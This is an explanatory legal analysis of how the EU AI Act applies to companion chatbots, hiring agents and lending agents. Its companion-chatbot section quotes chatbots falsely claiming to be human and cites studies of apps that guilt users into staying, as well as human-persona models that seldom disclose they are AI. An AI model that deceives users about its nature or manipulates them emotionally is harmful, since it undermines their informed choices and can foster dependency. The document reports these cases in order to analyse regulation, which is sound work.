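A single notice will probably not be enough for Nora. The European Commission cites companions as an example of systems that users may become emotionally attached to. It counts them among the riskier contexts that call for periodic reminders, along with systems that talk to children or to people at risk of addiction-like behaviour. It also wants a notice at least at the start of each session, so Jonas should see one every evening.

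The guidelines do not specify how often a chatbot should repeat the reminder within a session. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. Nora's company would have to choose an interval and be ready to justify it.

The guidelines say a system must disclose that it is AI when a user asks or seems confused. This rule is harder to follow for a companion than for a booking agent, because the company has instructed the model to play a human character. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes answers that chatbots gave in November 2026 to the question "Are you human?" On Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented or historical characters, one character answered "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" A chatbot playing Oscar Wilde replied "I am quite human, I assure you". These are single screenshots, so they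 do not show how common such answers are.

A provider in the EU that allowed its system to answer this way would depart from the Commission's guidelines. The provider might argue that a permanent label above the chat still met the Act's requirement. That argument looks weak if the character contradicts the label, since Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear.

Jonas may also be confused about whether Nora is a person even if he never asks. If he offers to pick her up from the station, the chatbot has to work out whether he means it or is playing along with a story. The guidelines do not discuss users who knowingly take part in fiction. A sensible design would let the chatbot stay in character during the story but drop the role when Jonas asks a sincere question or really plans to meet.

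If children are part of the target audience, the European Commission wants notices that are easy to understand, engaging, in the country's official language, and spread over time so that children remember them. For a twelve-year-old, "Nora is a computer program. She is not a real person" would work better than "This service uses generative AI".

### "I am human", "I am a psychologist" and "I have feelings"

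Article 50(1) is about whether the user is talking to a machine. It directly addresses a companion chatbot's claim to be human, but the chatbot can make other claims that matter just as much to the user.

Nora's life story includes a career as a psychologist. The chatbot could satisfy Article 50(1) by saying that it is an AI, while still claiming to be a licensed psychologist. Consumer law is better suited to this claim. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers about matters such as the trader's qualifications or the main characteristics of a service, if this is likely to affect a consumer's decision. National rules on professional titles may also apply.

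The claim to have feelings is the hardest to classify under the Act, which has no provision specifically about such claims. Another chatbot that Phillips quotes, from the companion app Nastia, said it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive in here". That answer seems to meet the disclosure duty, yet it encourages the user to treat the software as someone who can suffer. Consumer law may apply if the chatbot uses such claims commercially, for example by telling Jonas it will be heartbroken if he cancels his subscription.

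| Claim | Article 50(1) | Bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human" | Applies | Apply only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions are met | Applies if the claim is likely to affect a consumer's decision |
| "I am a licensed psychologist" | Does not apply | Same | Applies on the same condition, and is often the only one of the three that does |
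| "I have feelings" | Does not apply | Same; emotional dependency is the most likely route | May apply if the claim helps to sell or keep a subscription |

The last two columns differ mainly in whether significant harm is required. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. The bans have one, but they also protect people outside commercial settings and cover more than economic harm. If Jonas pays for three sessions with a fake psychologist and suffers no significant harm, only consumer law is likely to help him.

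### The ban on harmful manipulation

The Commission explains the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities in non-binding guidelines, which it formally adopted in July 2025. The guidelines divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, and a practice must meet all four to be banned. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists the same four.

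Selling Nora's app meets the first condition, which is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting psychological weaknesses. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person notices it.

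Suppose that whenever Jonas says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will lie awake alone and begs him to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found such tactics in about two in five of 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In the paper's experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

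The ban applies even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. According to the European Commission, a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it better ratings in training. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, provided the company took suitable preventive measures.

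Third, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally judge this by an average member of the group concerned, but may look at a particular individual where the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception could matter a great deal for companion chatbots, which adapt to each user.

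Open persuasion remains lawful, so the chatbot can appeal to a goal Jonas chose, for example by reminding him that he wanted to practise Spanish. If it makes him feel guilty until he cancels dinner with colleagues, it may well be distorting his behaviour.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause someone significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to do so. Authorities should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up slowly and is difficult to measure. There must also be a plausible causal link, so a company is not responsible for a user's depression if it results from life events the company could not foresee.

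As an example of the psychological harm the ban covers, the Commission describes a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Its second example falls outside the ban. That app is also human-like, responds to emotions and makes users more engaged, but does not otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

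A version of Nora that pleads with Jonas every night, discourages him from seeing other people and keeps doing so as his health declines would probably meet all four conditions. A version that chats warmly, accepts his goodnight and encourages him to join a sports club would not, even if he used it daily. Between these two, the outcome depends on how the app is likely to affect its users over months. A company that has never studied those effects will find it hard to tell whether its app meets the conditions, and so will an authority. The Commission also says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

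### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) also has four conditions, and the first and fourth match those of the ban on manipulation. The second requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of using a manipulative technique. The third again requires the system to materially distort behaviour, but nobody has to show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these groups already have a reduced ability to protect themselves.

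Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness as such. The Commission says loneliness can affect anyone and is therefore not a specific social or economic situation, although a system that exploits it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). Jonas's move to a new city does not bring him under Article 5(1)(b). A long-term mental illness might, as a disability, and temporary unemployment may count as an economic situation. For the typical lonely adult user, that leaves the ban in Article 5(1)(a), and a breach of that ban is harder to prove.

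Children have the strongest protection. The Commission describes a system that simulates human emotions in conversations with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The likely harms include anxiety, dependency and poorer social development. If the Nora chatbot told a thirteen-year-old girl that her friends did not understand her and only Nora did, and the girl withdrew from them and became seriously anxious, the app would probably meet the test of exploiting her age in a way likely to cause serious harm. An AI tutor with a cartoon face that praised her for finishing her fractions would engage her without exploiting her age in that way.

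When both bans seem to apply, the Commission chooses between them by looking at the dominant aspect of the practice. An app that pleads with every user to stay falls under Article 5(1)(a), while one that targets teenagers because they are easier to keep as users falls under Article 5(1)(b).

### An app that reads emotions or imitates a real person

Jonas can also call Nora. If the app analyses his voice to work out whether he is sad, it is an emotion recognition system, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Guessing his mood from the words he types does not count. Article 50(3) requires the deployer of such a system to inform the people exposed to it. The notice does not have to explain why the system is used, though data protection law may require that.

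Jonas is not a deployer, because he uses the app privately, so the duty has an effect only if the company is a deployer. It probably is, because one of the European Commission's examples of a proper notice is a message before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. That example makes sense only if the company that runs such a service can be its deployer. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is also high-risk, so this feature alone would bring the app under the high-risk rules from December 2027.

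Estimating a user's age from a selfie can trigger the same duty, because the app is assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The Commission gives age classification as an example of what Article 50(3) covers. The definition of biometric categorisation excludes functions that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, and the company might argue that its age check is one of these.

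Article 50(4) applies to deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons or things and would falsely appear authentic. If the company gives its character the face and voice of a well-known actor, it has to label the result visibly or audibly. Works that are evidently artistic or fictional may carry a more discreet label. A text-only imitation of Oscar Wilde is not a deepfake, because the definition does not cover text.

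If Jonas uploads photographs of a former girlfriend to change Nora's face, his private use exempts him from the labelling duty. The provider still has to add machine-readable marks, and data protection law and rights over a person's image remain relevant.

Nora's invented face is a more debatable case. The Act refers to resemblance to "existing persons", but the European Commission includes people who could plausibly exist and mentions realistic AI-generated personas, which stretches the word "existing". Even on the Commission's reading, the face must falsely appear authentic to the people who see it, so the context and their expectations matter. A permanent AI label next to the picture would be a simple way to remove most of the risk.

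If a companion that imitates a real person sends intimate pictures, it may fall under the new ban on non-consensual intimate images. Labelling such images does not make them lawful. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how "nudification" apps reach users through their platforms.

### What experiments show about disclosure

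People often fail to recognise a model that plays a human character. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 participants chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The participants knew that one of the two was a machine, which Jonas might not know without a notice, but he has months to find out and they had five minutes. Models have become much more capable since the study.

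Models with a human persona do not reliably disclose that they are AI. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) gave sixteen open-weight models professional roles and asked them where their expertise came from, across 19,200 trials. Disclosure rates ranged from under 3% to over 70% depending on the model. When first asked, models disclosed about a third of the time as financial advisers and less than 4% of the time as neurosurgeons. The questions were indirect, so models might disclose more often if asked "Are you human?" The results still suggest that a provider cannot rely on the model to disclose and has to test disclosure for each persona.

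Disclosure can change behaviour sharply when people would otherwise assume they are talking to a person. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers did, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. This supports a notice rule because it shows that people care whether they are talking to a machine, and it also shows why a company might prefer not to tell them.

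Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones. But people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from AI.

Attachment to a companion chatbot is different, because it often develops in people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of the companion app Replika. These users knew that Replika was a chatbot, but some had become emotionally dependent on it and felt that it had needs of its own that they had to look after. Forum posts cannot show how common this is.

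A larger study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less with other people. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Either way, knowing that ChatGPT is an AI did not prevent dependence. None of these studies tested the assumption in the Commission's guidelines that repeated reminders help established companion users.

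The evidence therefore supports Article 50(1) as a way to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but gives little reason to expect it to prevent dependency. The European Commission partly concedes this in its guidelines on the bans, saying that deceptive techniques may significantly affect people even when there is a notice.

Defenders of the rule can reply that, under Recital 132, it is meant to support informed decisions rather than prevent attachment, and that an adult who knows what Nora is and enjoys the conversations has made such a decision. They can add that a notice is easy to provide and that an authority can check it in minutes by asking the chatbot whether it is human, whereas proving significant harm may take years. This is a good answer for Jonas's decision to use a companion at all, but it is less convincing for the pleading farewells, which work even on people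 who know they are leaving a machine.

### Enforcement against companion apps

The known fines against companion apps in the EU come from Italy's data protection authority and are based on data protection law. In February 2023, the authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and had not checked users' ages. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) calls age verification the most immediate compliance test for such apps.

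On 9 July 2026, the same authority announced a fine of €158,000 against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The fine concerned data and the protection of minors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Character.AI 因数据和未成年人保护问题在意大利被罚 15.8 万欧元* (2026). The AI Act has so far played no visible part in enforcement against companion chatbots. Data protection law is easier to use because an authority can show that a company has no age check without proving that its chatbot manipulated anyone.

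The Commission has since proposed a rule aimed more directly at dependency. The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of companions accessible to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) writes that the proposal would also cover general conversational chatbots. It would not require the significant harm that makes Article 5 hard to apply, but Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a dependency that may emerge only over time. The proposal is not yet law, and the duty would not protect Jonas if his companion were closed to minors.

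## An office agent that is asked to screen job applicants

The Act's transparency duties and bans are the main rules for a booking agent or a companion chatbot. An office agent can also count as high-risk if its provider sells it for choosing staff or a customer starts using it that way.

Suppose a software company in Tallinn sells a general office agent for email, scheduling and documents, and a furniture retailer in Lyon buys it for its head office. The retailer advertises for a warehouse manager, and 340 people apply by email. Pauline Mercier, who runs recruitment, asks the agent to rank them. It reads the CVs and cover letters and gives her a list with the ten strongest applicants at the top.

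Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. It is less clear whether this makes the office agent a high-risk system, and whether the Tallinn company or the retailer must meet the requirements.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) covers products under the Annex I safety laws and the safety components of those products, but only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Software that controls a lift's emergency brake could qualify. An office agent that reads email would not, because it has no safety function and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

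Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The list is exhaustive, so an employment-related system is not high-risk unless its use appears there. Point 4(a) covers AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". It gives three examples: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering job applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions about a company's existing workers, such as promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring.

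The main guidance on these entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation on 19 May. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the guidelines were due in February. They were still a draft in early December 2026, and even the final version will not be binding.

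In the draft, the European Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as everything from the search for possible applicants until the employer has hired someone. Point 4(a) also covers the selection of self-employed people. A system falls under this point if it appreciably influences the process, for example by producing a shortlist, even if it does not decide who gets the job.

Pauline's ranking therefore falls under point 4(a) even if she reads every application herself and makes the final choice. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. Angene (2026) draws employers' attention to this point in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

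If one of the 340 applicants used his own agent to tailor his CV to the advertisement, that agent would fall outside point 4(a) because he, rather than the employer, controls it.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3), applied to four versions of the task

A system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk class if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) sets out four conditions, and a system has to meet only one. The European Commission does not add a separate test of risk, but it wants the conditions interpreted narrowly. The conditions apply to a whole system rather than a single request, so we can imagine the Tallinn company selling four versions of its agent for hiring.

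**Sorting files.** This version saves CVs from the inbox, converts them to one format, removes duplicates and files them by vacancy. It performs a narrow procedural task, which is one of the four conditions. The Commission exempts a similar system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The agent would lose the exemption if it labelled some applications "useful" and others "less useful", or hid the weaker ones.

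When someone uses an agent built on a language model to search the files, the agent can easily go beyond sorting. If Pauline asks for every CV that mentions warehouse work, it returns a set of documents, but if she asks whose warehouse experience is most convincing, it evaluates the applicants. The Commission's examples differ only slightly on this point, since it treats a tool that searches CVs against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist as high-risk.

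**Correcting a recruiter's notes.** After an interview, Pauline writes that an applicant knows logistics well, seems hesitant about night shifts and should come back for a second interview. The agent corrects her grammar and points out that she wrote "five years' experience" where the CV lists three. This improves the result of a completed human activity, and the Commission expressly accepts systems that flag errors or contradictions in finished work.

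The agent may not change the conclusion or the applicant's position. If it changed "hesitant about night shifts" to "unwilling to work nights", he could lose the job. The exception also does not apply if Pauline types a few keywords and the agent writes the assessment, because she has not completed the activity that the agent is supposed to improve.

**Flagging inconsistent past decisions.** This version compares the retailer's past hiring decisions and finds that one store rejected people with employment gaps far more often than the others. Article 6(3) exempts systems that detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Commission gives the example of a system that audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data.

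According to the Commission, the people involved must finish their assessment before the system starts its comparison. The system may show where a decision differs from earlier ones, but it may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. If the agent flags one of Pauline's rejections, she has to reconsider the case properly, looking at everything she took into account the first time.

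**Ranking candidates.** The version that ranks candidates is high-risk. The provider might argue that it meets the remaining condition, that the task is only preparatory, because Pauline still has to choose. The Commission would reject this argument. It accepts general supporting information as preparatory, such as references to the relevant rules, but not a recommendation or evaluation in a specific case. Its examples of high-risk outputs also include scores and "top 5 candidates" lists.

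The table shows how the draft applies to other requests a recruiter might make, assuming in each case that the provider sells a system for that task alone.

| Task | Classification under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge each application by email | Exempt | It has no effect on the applicant's chances |
| Arrange interview times | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Check a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | The answer is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
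| Write a job description from the recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | A person has already set the requirements |
| Write a job description and decide which qualifications to require | High-risk | The requirements affect who can get the job |
| Give applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk | The score influences who advances, and the system profiles people |
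| Promote the retailer as an employer without advertising a vacancy | Outside point 4(a) | Nobody is recruiting for a specific job |
| Answer new employees' questions about company policies | Outside point 4(a) | The recruitment is over |

An office agent's routine emails and meeting arrangements thus stay exempt when they are part of hiring. The strictest result in the table concerns job descriptions. "Write an advertisement for a warehouse manager" is a routine request, but an agent may well add a requirement for a degree or five years' experience that nobody asked for. The Commission is concerned that requirements based on biased data, such as past hiring patterns, can exclude disadvantaged groups.

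### Agents that combine several tasks

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents, but the European Commission would assess them as a single system. For example, one agent might extract skills from the CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third invite the ten best matches to an interview. The extraction and the invitations look procedural on their own, but the Commission's approach expressly covers agents that work together through linked actions.

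The draft contains two versions of this rule. In one paragraph, the Commission applies it to linked agents only if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it denies the exceptions to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Taken literally, the second version could make an agent that only arranges interviews high-risk simply because it works with other agents. That would contradict the Commission's scheduling example, so the Commission probably means the first version. The final guidelines should settle this, because many office agents now consist of several cooperating agents.

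### Why profiling removes the exceptions

If a system with a use listed in Annex III profiles people, it is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

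The four exceptions cover software that leaves the assessment of a person to somebody else. Profiling is itself such an assessment, so a provider whose system profiles applicants cannot argue that the system only helps with paperwork or that recruiters pay little attention to the profiles.

The European Commission regards classifying people as profiling only if it involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. An agent that estimates from applicants' career histories who is likely to resign within a year is profiling them, whereas one that records which applicants have a degree is only describing them. Ranking the 340 applicants by suitability is also profiling, which is a separate reason why that version of the agent cannot be exempt.

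The rule also protects recruiters. The agent that compares past decisions might report that Pauline is harsher than her colleagues and attribute this to her personality. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a system looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That system would qualify for an exception if it did not profile the recruiters. If an employer used such reports to judge its recruiters' work, the system might also fall under point 4(b).

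Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. If the retailer's agent predicts which customers will buy a sofa, it profiles them, but selling sofas is not an Annex III use.

### Documenting and registering an exempt system

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Before selling the system, they must document their assessment, and a market surveillance authority can ask to see it. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, identify the Annex III use it falls under and the exception the provider relies on, and explain why that exception applies and why the system does not profile people.

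The provider must also register the exempt system in a public EU database. The European Union kept this duty in the Digital Omnibus, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two items from the information that Annex VIII requires: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available. A job applicant will therefore be able to find out which exception a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

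The Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, which contains the registration duty. But the duty depends on a provider having used the exceptions in Article 6(3), and these do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so providers probably do not have to register before then.

### Which company is responsible

If the Tallinn company advertises that its agent "finds your best candidates", hiring is one of the agent's intended purposes. The agent is high-risk from the moment the company puts it on the market, even if no customer uses it for hiring. The company has to meet the requirements as the provider, and the retailer has the lighter duties of a deployer. Private employers do not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires of some other deployers. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticises this gap because biased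 hiring systems can do serious harm.

Since the whole system is high-risk, the company would have to meet the requirements even for customers who only want help with email. It might prefer to sell the hiring function as a separate product, but the European Commission would accept this only if the function were genuinely separable from the rest of the system.

The Tallinn company could instead forbid customers to use the agent for hiring. Under the draft, the European Commission would accept this exclusion only if the company stated it clearly, concretely and consistently in all its material. The law firm Gowling WLG also advises providers to be consistent. A ban in the terms of service would not help if the company's promotional video showed the agent shortlisting applicants. If the ban were consistent, Pauline's ranking would fall outside the agent's intended purpose, and hiring would not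 make the agent, as sold, high-risk.

The retailer may then become the provider. Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to another company in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

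The last situation fits the retailer, and the Act expressly includes general-purpose AI systems in it. The retailer, a furniture company, would therefore have to do the testing and paperwork that the Act normally requires of a software manufacturer.

It is unclear how much a customer has to do to change a system's intended purpose. Pauline only typed a request, and the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified. It would be harsh to make the retailer a provider because one employee made one request. But if requests never counted, the retailer could rank every applicant for years without anyone having to meet the provider's duties. A reasonable dividing line would be whether the customer has made ranking part of its hiring process, for example by connecting the agent to its applicant database or giving recruiters a standard instruction. The Commission is preparing separate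 guidelines on Article 25.

A careful employer would act now, for example by telling its staff which hiring tasks they may give the agent and blocking the agent's access to job applications for all other tasks.

### What the original provider must supply

Once the retailer becomes the provider, the Tallinn company is no longer the provider of that specific system. Unless the company has ruled out such changes, it must still give the retailer the documentation, disclosures and technical access that the amended Article 25 requires.

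The retailer might learn from the disclosures that the agent overlooks the later pages of long documents, or gives different answers when it reads the same files in a different order. Either fault could change the ranking of 340 applicants. With technical access, the retailer could run the same CVs through the agent under male and female names and compare the results. The Tallinn company may have no data on how fairly its agent ranks people, because it never designed the agent to rank people, so the retailer would have to produce that evidence itself.

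The European Union also added breaches of this duty to the infringements in Article 99(4), so an original provider that ignores the retailer's requests risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

If the Tallinn company has ruled out such changes, few retailers could meet the requirements without its help, so the only realistic choice would be to stop using the agent to rank applicants.

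Article 25 is among the postponed rules and does not yet apply to hiring, but the GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists this restriction among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. If the retailer let the agent reject 330 people without anyone looking at their applications, it could break data protection law today.

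### When the provider does not mention hiring

The case is most disputed if the Tallinn company advertises "one agent for everything your office does" and neither offers nor forbids its use in hiring. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet called it an "open question" whether agents qualify as high-risk.

On one view, a general-purpose agent capable of high-risk uses counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes them. The European Commission takes a version of this view in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent that reads documents can rank CVs, and most offices hire people, so on this view the Tallinn company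 would be selling a high-risk system.

On the opposing view, only the purposes the provider intended count, whatever else the system can do. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", and a company that has never thought about hiring has not intended that use. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. The Commission acknowledges this distinction but relies on what is foreseeable to decide what the provider intended.

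The European Commission's position is hard to reconcile with another passage of the draft, where it writes that a system for comparing tenders is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder. The difference may be that the tender system has a specific purpose, whereas a general office agent does not.

Both sides can use Article 25. It covers customers who change the purpose of a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so lawmakers must have expected some of these systems not to be high-risk. Supporters of the Commission's view can reply that these are the systems whose providers excluded high-risk uses. They can also cite Article 75(2) in the Act's 2024 text, which sets out how authorities should proceed when a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose may not comply with the Act. This suggests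 that lawmakers expected at least some of these systems would have to meet the requirements as sold.

The practical arguments also conflict. The Tallinn company knows its agent far better than a furniture retailer does, and it should not escape responsibility by keeping quiet about an obvious use. But hiring is only one entry in Annex III. If silence about a use were enough to make the company responsible for it, the company might also have to show that its agent was fit to grade exams and assess loan applications, and no small software company could test all of that.

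The Commission's reading is reasonable for a provider that promises "everything your office does", because promotional material is part of the definition of intended purpose and hiring is something offices do. It is less convincing for a provider that describes a few specific tasks and doesn't list the ones it never had in mind. The company's original description, "email, scheduling and documents", falls between these two cases. It limits what the agent does but not the context, so it could cover screening CVs, which are documents.

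The outcome of the dispute determines which company has to meet the requirements. If the agent was high-risk from the start, the Tallinn company is responsible for a ranking function it never tested, and the retailer is only a deployer. If it was not, the retailer may become the provider by using it to rank applicants. The words "has not been classified" could also cover an agent that its maker should have classified as high-risk but did not, in which case an authority might try to hold both companies responsible.

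Providers can easily avoid most of this uncertainty by excluding high-risk uses in all their material. The Commission's position will therefore probably lead more providers of general agents to exclude these uses than to meet the high-risk requirements. Applicants benefit only if employers respect those exclusions. Unless the Tallinn company also builds in a technical block, its agent will still rank the 340 applications when Pauline asks.

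## A lending agent that must meet the high-risk requirements

Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use under point 5(b) of Annex III. From 2 December 2027, an agent sold to banks for this purpose must therefore meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Other articles add duties for the agent's provider and for the bank.

Suppose a software company in Rotterdam sells such an agent to a bank in Valencia, which uses it for loans to buy or renovate a home. Tomás Vidal, a self-employed electrician, applies for €40,000 to renovate his flat. The agent fetches his account history from the bank's records, queries a public credit register and a private credit bureau, and reads the tax returns he uploaded. It then decides whether to lend and sends him a letter. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

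The type of credit may matter. According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems count mortgages, but not premium credit cards, as essential services. The limit to essential services comes from the heading of point 5. Point 5(b) itself does not mention any type of credit, so a lender that relies on the limit takes a risk. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt, but adding a fraud check to the Rotterdam agent would not exempt the rest of it.

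### Risk management, data and documentation (Articles 9 to 11)

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must eliminate risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where risks remain, it must add controls and give the deployer information.

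For an agent, this means examining every tool as well as the model. The credit register may return the record of a different Tomás Vidal, or the credit bureau may be offline and the agent may decide without its data. The company could reduce both risks with ordinary software that blocks the letter until the file contains an answer from each source and the identity numbers match.

The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. An agent may handle the same application differently each time, so the provider would have to run test applications from start to finish repeatedly, including some with missing or contradictory records. The Act does not set a figure for the thresholds, so the provider might choose to allow at most one letter in 10,000 to contradict the recorded decision.

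Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must check the data for biases and account for where customers will use the system. For example, a system trained on Dutch payment records may estimate a self-employed Spaniard's income poorly.

The company probably did not train the model and cannot inspect the data its maker used. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement under which the model's maker supplies the necessary information and technical access. For systems developed without training, Article 10 applies only to the testing data, but it is unclear whether this covers a company that builds on a model somebody else trained.

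Tomás's tax returns and credit register entries are "input data", which Article 10 does not cover. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the data rules for assuming a finite dataset that exists before deployment, whereas agents keep collecting data as they work. For the lending agent, this gap is partly filled by the bank's duty to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and by Article 15, which requires the agent to cope with errors in its surroundings. Data protection law governs the accuracy of the credit register itself.

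Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date and make it available to authorities for ten years. Nannini and colleagues think the provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. For the lending agent, the documentation would also need to record the model version, the agent's standing instructions and anything it remembers between applications. Small companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

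### Logs and instructions for the bank (Articles 12 and 13)

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. The Act does not list the events for a lending system, but *prEN 18229-1*, CEN's draft European standard on logging, is more specific. Under its definition of traceability, an authority or the provider must be able to tell from the logs whether the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. Under the draft, an event can also be the absence of something expected, such as a reply from the credit bureau.

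If the agent refuses Tomás, the logs should therefore show not just the final score but also which sources the agent queried, what they returned, which model version and instructions it used, and whether an employee approved the letter.

The company and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires keeping the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It could easily take longer than six months to notice that an agent refuses too many self-employed applicants. But the logs contain sensitive financial details, so data protection law limits how long the bank may keep them.

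Article 13 requires instructions that help the deployer interpret the system's output. They must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. If the agent tends to underestimate irregular incomes, the company has to tell the bank. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached a decision, so the bank's staff need access to the underlying figures.

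### Human oversight (Article 14)

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text, under which the people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

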